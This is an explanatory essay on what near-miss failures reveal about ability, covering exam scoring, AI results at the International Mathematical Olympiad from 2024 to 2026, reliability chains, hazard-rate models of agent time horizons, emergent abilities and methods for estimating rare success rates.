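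One explanation is that failure drove out the weaker scientists, which would make the rest look better without anyone having improved. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing narrow winners until both groups had lost the same share of people. They removed winners who had published many papers but few highly cited ones, which made the remaining winners look stronger. The near-miss group still did better, so this kind of selection probably does not explain the whole difference. The researchers think failure may have taught those who stayed something or made them work harder, but none of the changes they could measure, such as new collaborators, institutions or research topics, explained the gap.

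The evidence that the near-miss itself caused the improvement is weaker than the headline comparison suggests. That comparison counts papers, and papers by the same scientist are not independent. A further analysis used the funding line to isolate the effect of the decision, and estimated that a near-miss raised a paper's chance of being highly cited by 6.1 percentage points and average citations by 34%. The p-values were 0.041 and 0.046, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the results are only slightly stronger evidence than if the p-values had been just over it.

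## Total scores and the abilities they hide

A total score can mislead even when luck plays no part. Suppose half the questions on the 100-item exam are about anatomy and half about pharmacology. One candidate scores 35 in anatomy and 34 in pharmacology, another scores 50 and 19, and both miss the threshold of 70 by a point. The first could pass by learning slightly more of either subject. The second already has full marks in anatomy and needs one more mark in pharmacology, but would then pass while still getting 60% of the pharmacology questions wrong.

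A mark counts the same towards a total wherever it comes from, so strength in one area offsets weakness in another. Examiners call this compensatory scoring. It makes sense when one ability can substitute for another, as when a translator with a modest vocabulary is quick with a dictionary, but it makes less sense for pilots, because skill at take-off can't make up for bad landings.

### Tests that require a pass in every part

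Conjunctive scoring requires candidates to pass each part of a test separately. Many driving tests work this way, so a learner who cannot park fails even with a perfect theory paper. A fail shows which part the candidate did not pass, and a strength in one part cannot mask a serious weakness in another.

The drawback is that each part has fewer items than the whole exam, so chance has more influence on the result. Suppose the examiners split the 100 items into five subjects of 20 and require 14 correct answers in each, which is still 70%. A candidate with a true success rate of 75% in every subject would pass on the total about 90% of the time, but would pass all five subjects only about 30% of the time. In roughly three in ten of the failures, this candidate would fail only one subject, by one mark, despite having no weak subject.

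### Gaps between items

A test's resolution is the smallest difference in ability that it can detect, and it depends on how its items are spaced in difficulty. If a high-jump contest has bars at only 1.50 and 2.00 metres, two jumpers who clear the lower bar and fail the higher one might have best jumps of 1.55 and 1.95 metres. Telling them apart requires a bar between their best jumps, and adding more bars at the original two heights would help little.

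The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students, combines offsetting with wide gaps between items. Contestants attempt six problems over two 4.5-hour sessions. Each problem is worth up to 7 marks, for a maximum total of 42. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Medals depend only on the total. About 8% of contestants receive gold, so the threshold varies with the difficulty of the paper and the strength of the field. It was 29 in 2024 and 2026, and 35 in 2025. A score of 28 would have missed gold by one mark in 2024 and 2026, and by seven in 2025.

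### One mark short in 2024

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports a score of 28, with full marks on four problems and none on the two combinatorics problems. The company's AlphaGeometry 2 system solved the geometry problem, and its AlphaProof system solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

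The conditions differed from those of the contest. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. Under the students' time limit, they would have scored lower and missed by more than one mark.

One interpretation of the result is that the systems lacked a single mark of partial credit, but the amount of mathematics needed to earn a mark varies between olympiad problems. Chen (2025), in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, recalls a 2017 problem where contestants could earn the first mark by stating some simple solutions, without proving that there were no others. Many students got 4 or 5 marks for what he considers minor progress. On another problem that year, which he rates as equally hard, markers gave almost no partial credit.

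AlphaProof was poorly suited to earning such marks. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that each of its attempts ends either with a complete proof or when time runs out. A version that also submitted its most promising fragments might have reached 29 without being able to prove anything more.

The other interpretation is that the systems lacked the ability to solve a whole type of problem. Chen, who coaches the US team, rates problems in steps of 5, where 5 is very easy by olympiad standards, 25 is medium and 50 is "brutal". AlphaProof solved an algebra problem he rates at 40, which only five contestants solved, but failed a combinatorics problem he rates at 35. If a single ability determined the results, AlphaProof should have been more likely to solve the combinatorics problem than the algebra one.

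That pattern alone is modest evidence. The two ratings differ by one step on a scale that Chen himself calls subjective. The two problems that Google DeepMind's systems missed were among the three hardest on the exam, and two problems picked at random from those three would both be combinatorics problems one time in three.

In the combinatorics problem that Chen rates at 35, a snail has to cross a large grid containing hidden monsters, and contestants must find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing. The problem needs almost no mathematical background. According to the blog post *alphaproof and the imo*, AlphaProof made no progress on it, and the human team took more than a day just to express it in Lean. Thinking about a strategy for the snail comes naturally to people, but a formal definition has to specify what the snail knows after each attempt and how that determines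 its next path.

The algebra problem suited AlphaProof much better. Human solutions build up general facts about the function in question, whereas AlphaProof worked through a very long list of cases. The type of problem it couldn't solve may therefore have been problems that are awkward to state formally, rather than combinatorics problems as such. In either case, one more mark on another problem would have changed the medal without making AlphaProof any better able to solve the snail problem.

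### Exactly gold in 2025

A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved the same five problems and scored 35, exactly the gold threshold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google's system read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. OpenAI's model also wrote its proofs in ordinary language under contest time limits. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, while Google had official certification. Either model would have dropped to silver if a marker had found one small gap in one proof.

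Chen's ratings show how different the two papers were:

| Problem | 2024 type and rating | Google DeepMind, 2024 | 2025 type and rating | Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra, 5 | Solved | Combinatorics and geometry, 5 | Solved |
| 2 | Number theory, 25 | Solved | Geometry, 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Combinatorics, 45 | Unsolved | Number theory, 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Geometry, 10 | Solved | Number theory, 15 | Solved |
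| 5 | Combinatorics, 35 | Unsolved | Algebra, 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Algebra, 40 | Solved | Combinatorics, 50 | Unsolved |

An IMO paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 paper had only one hard problem, which was one of only three IMO problems since 2000 that Chen had rated 50 for difficulty. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result therefore showed only that the models' ability lay somewhere between "medium" and "brutal". Solving the five easier problems did not show a new level of ability, because in May Deep Think had already solved a US contest problem rated 30. Failing the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

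An invented example shows how much the spacing matters. Suppose that a system solves every problem up to its own level on Chen's scale and gets no marks on harder ones. A system at level 30 would have scored 21 in 2024, eight marks short of gold, but 35 in 2025. A system at level 40 would have scored 35 in both years. The two systems would therefore have been 14 marks apart in 2024 but tied in 2025. For the same reason, as Epoch AI points out, the 2025 result could not show whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof, whose best solution in 2024 was to a problem rated 40.

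Epoch AI credits the models with a gain in reliability. Each model had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was available before the contest, solved the 2025 problem rated 25 and got substantial partial credit on the two rated 15, but only when testers took the best of four attempts.

The interval from 25 to 50 still depends on the assumption that problems harder for people are also harder for AI, and Epoch AI's own account gives a reason to doubt this. None of the publicly available models in those tests solved Problem 1, the easiest on the exam for humans. A person can see its crucial step by picturing a line along the side of a triangle, while the two experimental models proved that step with paragraphs of algebra. A model that can solve a problem rated 25 but not one rated 5 has no single position on Chen's scale, so the interval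 gives at best a rough idea of its ability.

The gold-level scores also didn't show that anyone had closed the 2024 gap. The only combinatorics problems on the 2025 paper were rated 5 and 50, at the two ends of the difficulty scale, and neither was close to the snail problem. In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that every publicly available model still failed the snail problem. The public version of Deep Think got it wrong in all six attempts. The version that scored 35 was different and may have done better, but its score alone is little evidence either way.

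### Full marks in 2026

In July 2026 several AI systems scored a perfect 42. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports perfect scores for models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu. An American investor gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and all four scored 42. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well.

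A less successful system from the same contest is more useful for understanding the 2024 result. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model. It received full marks on four problems and one mark on each of the other two, for a total of 30 against a gold threshold of 29. Without those two marks it would have scored 28 from four complete solutions and nothing else, the same as Google DeepMind's systems in 2024. Two marks of partial credit turned a near-miss into a narrow pass, so the partial-credit interpretation is correct about how medals are decided.

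Those two marks also didn't show that the system was closer to solving one problem than the other. Moshkov and colleagues left it running after the deadline. After nearly eight and a half hours in total, it produced a new answer to Problem 6, which independent mathematicians gave 4 out of 7. Its answer to Problem 3 did not improve. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 Problems* (2026) presents Problem 3 as a game in which two rivals mark a stick, cut it and take turns claiming the pieces. Like the snail problem, it asks what a player can guarantee in the worst case.

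The system's own checks overestimated its marks on Problems 3 and 6. By the deadline, its internal scoring gave a total of about 32, and a separate jury of language models later gave a similar total. The two-mark excess over the official score came entirely from these two problems. A developer relying on those checks would have thought the unsolved problems were closer to completion than the official markers did.

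The perfect scores show that by 2026 developers had systems able to solve every problem on that year's paper, including a game of strategy. But the gap in 2024 may still have been large, because fast progress can close even a large gap within two years.

The new systems also worked differently. AlphaProof searched for formal proofs with a specialised network of 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Most of the systems that did well in 2025 and 2026 were general language models writing in ordinary prose, which can start on a problem like the snail's without anyone first defining a strategy in Lean. If a new method removed the obstacle, we can learn little from its success about how close the old method was to overcoming it.

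However, Epoch AI notes that Harmonic's system, which writes formal proofs as AlphaProof did, solved the same five problems in 2025. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that a system mainly using GPT-5.6 solved formalised versions of all six 2026 problems, with no partial credit given. These results count against the idea that formal systems could never do combinatorics. But GPT-5.6 is a general language model, so the results do not show that AlphaProof needed only a small adjustment.

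Better software around an existing model can sometimes raise its score. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) ran several models on the 2026 problems, first in each developer's own coding tool and then in AutoFyn. AutoFyn makes a model work in rounds and looks for counterexamples to its claims. Every model with room to improve scored higher in AutoFyn, although its parameters stayed the same. Someone who believes that the 2024 systems had only a small capability gap could reasonably cite gains like these.

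The evidence better fits the view that the 2024 systems lacked the ability to solve a certain type of problem. AlphaProof had no partial solution to the snail problem that better software could have improved. Public language models were still failing that problem thirteen months later, after two laboratories had reached the gold threshold on an exam with no comparable problem.

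## Tasks in which every step must succeed

One false step invalidates a proof, although an olympiad contestant can still win a medal with a problem unsolved because the other problems also earn marks. Many practical tasks, like proofs, fail if a single step is wrong. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number doesn't reach the intended recipient, and one bug in a program's login screen can lock every user out. In such tasks, a small difference in reliability per step becomes a large difference in how often the whole task succeeds. A failure near the end can therefore come from a system that usually passes or from one that almost never does.

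### The chain formula

Suppose that a task has n steps, that a system succeeds at each step with probability p, and that the steps are independent, so success at one does not change the chance of success at the next. The chance of getting through two steps is p × p, and the chance of getting through all n is pⁿ. For a task of 100 steps, this gives:

| Success rate per step | Attempts that finish all 100 steps | Failed attempts that get past step 80 |
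|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 1% |
| 99% | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 19% |

A rise of four percentage points per step, from 95% to 99%, makes the system finish about sixty times as often.

The last column gives the share of failures that would look like near-misses. Even a system that completes the whole task 90% of the time has only about a fifth of its failures in the last fifth of the task, because its rare errors are almost equally likely to occur anywhere. A failed attempt is about 12 times as likely to have got past step 80 if the system succeeds at 99% of steps rather than 95%, but only 1.5 times as likely if it succeeds at 99.9% rather than 99%. A late failure is therefore poor evidence that a system is nearly ready to use, although it is good evidence that the system is not hopeless.

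### A first error at step 90

Suppose a system attempting a 100-step task makes its first error at step 90. The simplest estimate of its error rate is 1 in 90. At that rate, it would already complete all 100 steps in (89/90)¹⁰⁰, or about 33%, of attempts.

How much it has to improve depends on the threshold, even if a failed attempt gets 90% of the way through in every case. To finish half of its attempts, it needs an error rate of about 1 in 145, which is 38% lower than its current rate. To finish 90% of them, it needs a rate of about 1 in 950, or roughly ten times fewer errors than it makes now. To finish 99%, it would need to make about 110 times fewer.

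One attempt also leaves the error rate very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval runs from about one error in 25 steps to about one in 3,600, so the system might finish anywhere from 2% to 97% of its attempts. Logs from repeated attempts would narrow this range. Ten errors in 900 steps, for example, would give the same estimate of 1 in 90 but put the likely finishing rate between about 15% and 60%.

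### Counting reliability in nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each extra nine cuts errors by a factor of ten. Going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine errors in ten, whereas going from 50% to 60% removes only one in five, although it is a much larger gain in percentage points.

Nines also make a chain's reliability easier to calculate. When errors are rare, the chance of failing somewhere in a chain of n steps is about n times the chance of failing at one step. A chain of 100 steps therefore has two fewer nines than a single step, and a chain of 1,000 has three fewer. A system with three nines per step has about one nine over 100 steps, which is the 90% in the table. The system that failed at step 90 has just under two nines per step and needs about three to finish 90% of the time, so it is about one nine short.

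The difficulty of adding another nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, depends on what causes the errors, which the arithmetic does not show. If nearly all the errors have a common cause, such as a program that misreads American dates, one repair might remove them. If each error has its own cause, someone has to find and fix nine out of every ten causes.

### Ord's constant-hazard model

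Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to working time instead of steps. He used data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, which are models that take actions such as running code. METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and compared their success rates with the time people needed for the same tasks.

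A hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Ord's model assumes that an agent has a constant hazard rate for each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls by half with each additional half-life:

chance of success = 0.5^(task length / half-life)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work cannot just do it twice. The half-life is the same as the agent's 50% time horizon, which is the time humans need for tasks that the agent completes half the time.

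The model also predicts the task length at which an agent reaches any other success rate. That length is about a third of the half-life for 80%, a seventh for 90%, a seventieth for 99% and a 700th for 99.9%. An agent that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks would reach 90% only on tasks of about 9 minutes, 99% on tasks of 52 seconds and 99.9% on tasks of 5 seconds. METR's horizons were doubling every seven months when Ord wrote. At that pace, going from 90% to 99% on tasks of a given length would take roughly two years, and going from 99% to 99.9% would take roughly two more.

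The early evidence fitted Ord's prediction reasonably well. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The 80% horizon was therefore about a quarter of the 50% horizon. Ord had predicted a third, and he considered the difference within the noise. His curve fitted the six agents he examined about as well as METR's curve did, although his had one adjustable number and METR's had two.

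If the hazard rate is constant, how far an agent got before failing matters only as evidence about that rate. When an agent fails 55 minutes into a one-hour task, the stretch it had reached was no harder than the start, and its chance of failing in the next minute was the same.

By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to the data. This curve adds a number, k, that describes how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is lower. The estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and all were significantly below 1. For people, k was about 0.37.

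If an agent's hazard, or risk of failing at each moment, falls as a task goes on, the agent does better than the constant-hazard model predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. In a Weibull model with a k of 0.6, the 99% horizon is about a 1,200th of the 50% horizon, compared with a seventieth under constant hazard. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and puts the 99% horizon about twenty times higher. Ord prefers the Weibull but describes 99% horizons as "deeply uncertain". Two people who agree on an agent's 50% horizon can therefore disagree by a factor of twenty about its 99% horizon.

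### Repairs and hard steps

The chain formula applies only if every error causes the attempt to fail, but people catch many of their mistakes before they matter. Suppose the system with an error rate of 1 in 90 learned to notice and repair nine in ten of its errors. It would make as many mistakes as before, but its rate of uncorrected errors would fall to 1 in 900, and it would finish 89% of its attempts instead of 33%. A good checking routine might therefore close the gap much faster than making each step more reliable.

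The formula also treats all steps as equally hard. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a system succeeds 99.99% of the time at every step except the 90th, where it succeeds 5% of the time. The system reaches step 90 in 99% of its attempts, usually fails there, and finishes about 5% of the time. Halving its error rate on the easy steps would barely change how often it finishes.

A single log ending at step 90 looks the same whether the system makes scattered errors or got stuck on one hard step. Two or three more attempts would probably show which is happening. A system with a constant error rate of 1 in 90 per step makes its first error at exactly step 90 in only 0.4% of attempts, so if the next two attempts also stop there, the step itself is almost certainly the problem.

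These explanations are hard to separate without repeated attempts, as METR's data show. People's success rate fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. He also noted that combining people of different ability would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard.

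Mixing easy and hard tasks has the same effect on an agent's curve, making the hazard seem to fall even though it is constant within every task. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 100 minutes on the rest. It would succeed on 56% of 20-minute tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, its success rate on 40-minute tasks would be the square of that, or 31%. The actual rate would be 41%, because most of the successes at that length come from the easier tasks.

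Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that every falling-hazard curve Hamilton fitted could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or even a rising one. Running the same task more than once helps resolve this ambiguity, but measuring the curve more precisely would not. If every one-hour task is a coin flip for an agent, two runs of the same task both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always solves half of those tasks and never solves the others, both runs succeed 50% of the time.

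Real agents lie between these extremes, but their repeated runs agree more often than independent runs would. Zhao cites Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, who found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all passes or all fails, compared with about 60% expected under independence. Zhao also cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found that requiring four successes out of four shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4. If the hazard were constant within each task, the factor would be 4, because succeeding four times would be as hard as succeeding once on a task four times as long.

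Zhao's own estimates contradict a falling hazard for the five strongest models in METR's earlier data release. In a later release, the same comparison between separate batches of runs contradicted it for three of the five models with enough data. In an analysis restricted to tasks that METR had timed people on, the estimates did not clearly contradict it for any of ten leading models. The estimates also depend on several assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

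If Zhao's result is right, it has two possible causes. Errors may compound, so that an agent becomes more likely to fail as it goes on. Or a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent. Researchers would have to test agents on the same task cut to several lengths to distinguish between these causes.

Repeated attempts at the same task often all succeed or all fail, so an agent that has just failed a task will probably fail it again, however far it got. Multiplying average success rates per step can therefore greatly overestimate its chances.

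### Eleven checks out of twelve

*IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents working in a software editor. The researchers gave 15 models five attempts at each of 80 programming tasks. They wrote the code for the tasks themselves and never published it, so that models could not have seen it in training. Automated checks, hidden from the agents, decided whether each attempt passed, and one failed check failed the whole task.

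On one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each passed 11 of the 12 checks (91.7%) in all five attempts but never passed the task. If each check were an independent step with an 11 in 12 chance of success, a model would pass all 12 in 35% of attempts and have an 89% chance of passing the task at least once in five attempts. The chance that three such models would all fail every time is about 1 in 700. The models probably failed for the same reason each time, as happens when a task has one hard step.

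GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max both passed this task in full, so some models of the time could do it. The other three models did not lack general ability either. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, solved 88.75% of the 80 tasks at least once, more than Codex Max's 85%.

Mateega and colleagues suggest that failures like these are often "almost there" and that a developer should correct the output by hand instead of starting again. They think the missed check probably concerned the format of the output or an unusual case in the requirements. But elsewhere in the paper, they treat the same task as a sign of how well models handle asynchronous code, in which several operations overlap in time. Passing 11 of 12 checks does not show whether the failure came from a formatting mistake, which could take a developer a minute to fix, or from a misunderstanding of asynchronous code, which might affect many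 other tasks.

How close a model is to passing also depends on whether anyone tells it what went wrong. A model shown the failed check might well fix the program at once, but five attempts without that feedback brought these models no closer to passing.

A failure can mean different things for different models. Of the 80 tasks, Sonnet solved 70 at the first attempt and 71 in five attempts, so only one of its ten initial failures turned into a pass. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 25 at the first attempt and 57 in five, so more than half of its initial failures turned into passes with no change to the model. After a single failure from each, DeepSeek would be more likely to pass that task on a second try, although Sonnet was by far the stronger model.

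### Consistency on easy questions

A system that has to answer correctly every time also faces a chain of steps, and it fails as soon as it makes one mistake, even if each question is easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

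The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and across the variants in a question family, their average score fell to 86%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Multiplying probabilities can by itself produce a fall of this size, since four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be correct are all correct 89% of the time. To get all four right 99% of the time, a model would have to make about one-twelfth as many mistakes.

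Each of 12 representative models could solve at least 98.5% of the families if a single success was enough. Their consistent scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Recording only whether a model had ever succeeded would make them look almost equally capable, although some were far more dependable than others.

These scores probably understate how reliable the models are on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than it did on text. A product that never handles pictures may therefore be closer to the required reliability than the overall score suggests, while one that reads photographs may be further away. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*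 reports "significant progress" by leading models on these questions over the six months before the launch.

### Sudden gains from smooth progress

The chain formula is also central to a dispute about how AI abilities develop. In 2022, Wei and colleagues compared accuracy with model size for several families of language models, including GPT-3 and PaLM. On tasks such as arithmetic and translation, scores jumped at a certain size instead of rising steadily, so the models seemed to acquire some abilities suddenly as they grew. The researchers called these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend from smaller models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) summarises the work.

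Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets no credit unless every digit is right. If its digits are independent, the chain formula gives:

| Accuracy per digit | All ten digits right | Exactly nine right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 70% | 3% | 12% |
| 80% | 11% | 27% |
| 90% | 35% | 39% |
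| 95% | 60% | 32% |
| 99% | 90% | 9% |

A model whose accuracy per digit rises steadily from 50% to 99% will seem to make no progress for a long time and then improve very quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results with continuous measures, which give partial credit for answers closer to the right one, and most of the jumps became smooth curves. Hong and Hong note that Schaeffer's group accepted that some jumps might be real.

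On this view, a model can make a lot of progress and still score zero. A model with 50% accuracy per digit would get every answer wrong on about nine in ten tests of 100 questions, and a model that guessed digits at random would do so on practically all of them. Scoring each digit separately would easily tell the two models apart, but it would take thousands of attempts to do this by counting fully correct answers.

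A near-miss is more informative than a zero here, but only if the number of passes is also known. Answers with exactly nine correct digits are about as common at 70% per-digit accuracy as at 99%. At 70%, these near-misses outnumber passes by more than four to one, while at 99%, passes outnumber near-misses by about ten to one. Someone who counts only near-misses could easily confuse a poor model with an excellent one.

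### Thresholds that survive continuous scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps in performance that better scoring did not remove. They trained more than 30 language models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then compared them by training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on 12 sets of questions, whatever their size.

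On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered academic exams and school mathematics in the two languages, models did no better than chance (about 25% on MMLU, a four-option exam) until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two academic exams with continuous measures. The probability that a model assigned to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score, which combines the errors in the probabilities for all four options, improved both before and after that threshold. They argue that the early improvement does not necessarily mean better answers, and a simple case supports them. A model that assigns all its probability to one random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. If it learns to spread the probability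 equally over the four options, its score falls to 0.75, although it is no better at picking the right one.

The evidence is weaker for mathematics, because the continuous rescoring covered only the multiple-choice exams. A model must get a whole calculation right to answer a mathematics question, so the chain formula could still explain the threshold in mathematics.

If Du and colleagues are right, a chance-level score is very little help in judging how far a model is from beating chance. Models with losses of 2.3 and 3 would both score about 25% on MMLU, even though the first is just short of 2.2, the loss at which scores begin to rise. Two or three extra correct answers would not make the weaker model a near-miss, since they would probably be lucky guesses. Training loss would distinguish the two models, but researchers can use it to measure the remaining distance only after they have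 located the threshold from other models that crossed it. The 2.2 threshold is also specific to one mixture of training text and would not carry over directly to models trained on another.

### Training runs that succeed or fail

Luck during training can also affect whether a model acquires an ability. Each training run begins from random settings determined by a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) trained small models with hundreds of different seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters. Some runs had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not, although only the seed differed.

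All-or-nothing scoring did not cause the clusters. The runs still divided into successes and failures when Zhao and colleagues measured each model's worst error on any single digit of an answer, which changes continuously as the model improves. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once successful runs became the majority. Researchers usually train only one model at each size because of the cost, so they could see either a sudden gain or a steady one, depending on their random seeds.

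Size still mattered, since models with one layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were. Some runs succeeded with three layers, but most succeeded only in considerably deeper models. A one-layer model's failure is therefore evidence of a real limit, while a three-layer model's failure may only mean that the run was unlucky.

The researchers found a similar pattern in an existing language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its final layers at random 80 times and trained each copy further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the copies scored close to zero. At 10%, the copies split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or above, and the split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure. Above 20%, every copy scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. A version of the model three times as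 large consistently reached that level at 10%.

Guessing would score about 25%, so a score near zero means that a copy is not giving valid answers. The two groups differed mainly in whether a copy had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. This suggests another explanation for the MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found. The models may have needed to learn the format before their knowledge could affect the score. In that case the jump would be real, but it would show a sudden gain in a fairly narrow skill, not in academic knowledge.

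These experiments leave open the possibility that if a model scores zero, another run of the same design would pass. Its developer might need only to retrain with a different seed, even if the failed model would need a lot of further training. A middling score is harder to interpret. When runs form two clusters, few land in between, so a near-miss may be a weak member of the successful group instead of a failing model that has almost learned the skill. Training more copies would help to show which it is, but while this is affordable for a model with half a billion parameters, it is prohibitively expensive for the largest ones.

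## Ways to measure how far a failing system is from passing

Few developers can afford to retrain a large model just to learn whether a failure was bad luck, but running the same model again is much cheaper. They can also test it on one stage of the task at a time, give it hints, repair its work, look for the cause of the failure or raise its budget. These methods can give very different estimates of how far the same failure was from a pass, and some of them are badly biased.

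### Repeating the attempt until one succeeds

A test of 100 attempts can't distinguish a system that succeeds once in 20,000 tries from one that never succeeds, because both will almost certainly score zero. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) solved this with a method called PassUntil, which generates answers and checks each one until a chosen number, r, have passed. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and generally gave up after 100,000 attempts.

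They trained two series of language models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. Some of the small models had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would have recorded as zero, and the rates rose steadily as the models grew. Schaeffer's group had found similar hidden progress by giving partial credit. PassUntil keeps the all-or-nothing standard, so it measures the success rate people care about.

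Hu and colleagues then used the smaller models to predict how the largest would do. They assumed that a model's error on each piece of a correct answer shrinks as a power of its size, and the chain formula then gives

success rate = exp(−*c* × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and *c* and α are constants fitted to the smaller models' results. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% for the 2.4-billion-parameter model in the first series, and the measured rate was 5.990%.

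Some of that precision was probably luck. The same procedure was off by about 3% on HumanEval in the second series, 2% on questions about dates and 19% on guessing films from emoji. The largest model was also only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, so these were short extrapolations.

The formula failed on another group of eight tasks, in which models had to pick up deliberately odd patterns from a few examples. On five of them, the growth in success rates accelerated with model size in a way the formula does not allow. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts. A success rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore shows that a model can occasionally succeed, but forecasting a larger model's success rate also requires knowing how the rate changes with size.

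A rate based on a single pass is very imprecise. If the first pass comes on attempt 20,000, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 5,400 to about 1 in 790,000. The estimate, which is 1/K when the first pass comes on attempt K, is also biased upwards because an occasional early pass makes it very large. For a system with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, the average of many estimates would be about ten times too high. Waiting for two passes reduces the average to about twice the true rate, and waiting for ten reduces it to about 1.1 times. However, ten passes take ten times as many attempts as one, on average.

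PassUntil also needs a task that guessing cannot pass, because lucky guesses would hide any small real improvement. A person or program then has to check every answer. Automatic tests make this easy for short programs, but 100,000 attempts at a one-hour task would take more than eleven years of running time.

### Multiplying the success rates of stages

In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two shortcuts for estimating how often an AI agent would succeed at a task it rarely completes. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested both in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024).

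One shortcut uses milestones, stages that the agent is supposed to complete in a fixed order. The evaluator measures how often the agent completes each stage once it has completed the earlier ones, then multiplies the rates. Suppose a task has three stages and the agent completes each stage 10% of the time, so that it completes the whole task once in 1,000 attempts on average. If the agent attempted the whole task 100 times, there would be a 90% chance that it never succeeded. With 100 attempts at each stage, it would succeed about ten times per stage, and the product of the measured rates would typically be within about 50% of the true rate, or roughly between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 700.

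To test a later stage, the evaluator has to start the agent partway through the task. Phuong and colleagues gave the agent a human-written solution to the earlier stages. Højmark and colleagues continued from one of the agent's own successful runs, picked at random. A tidy human solution could make the next stage easier than the agent's own messier work would.

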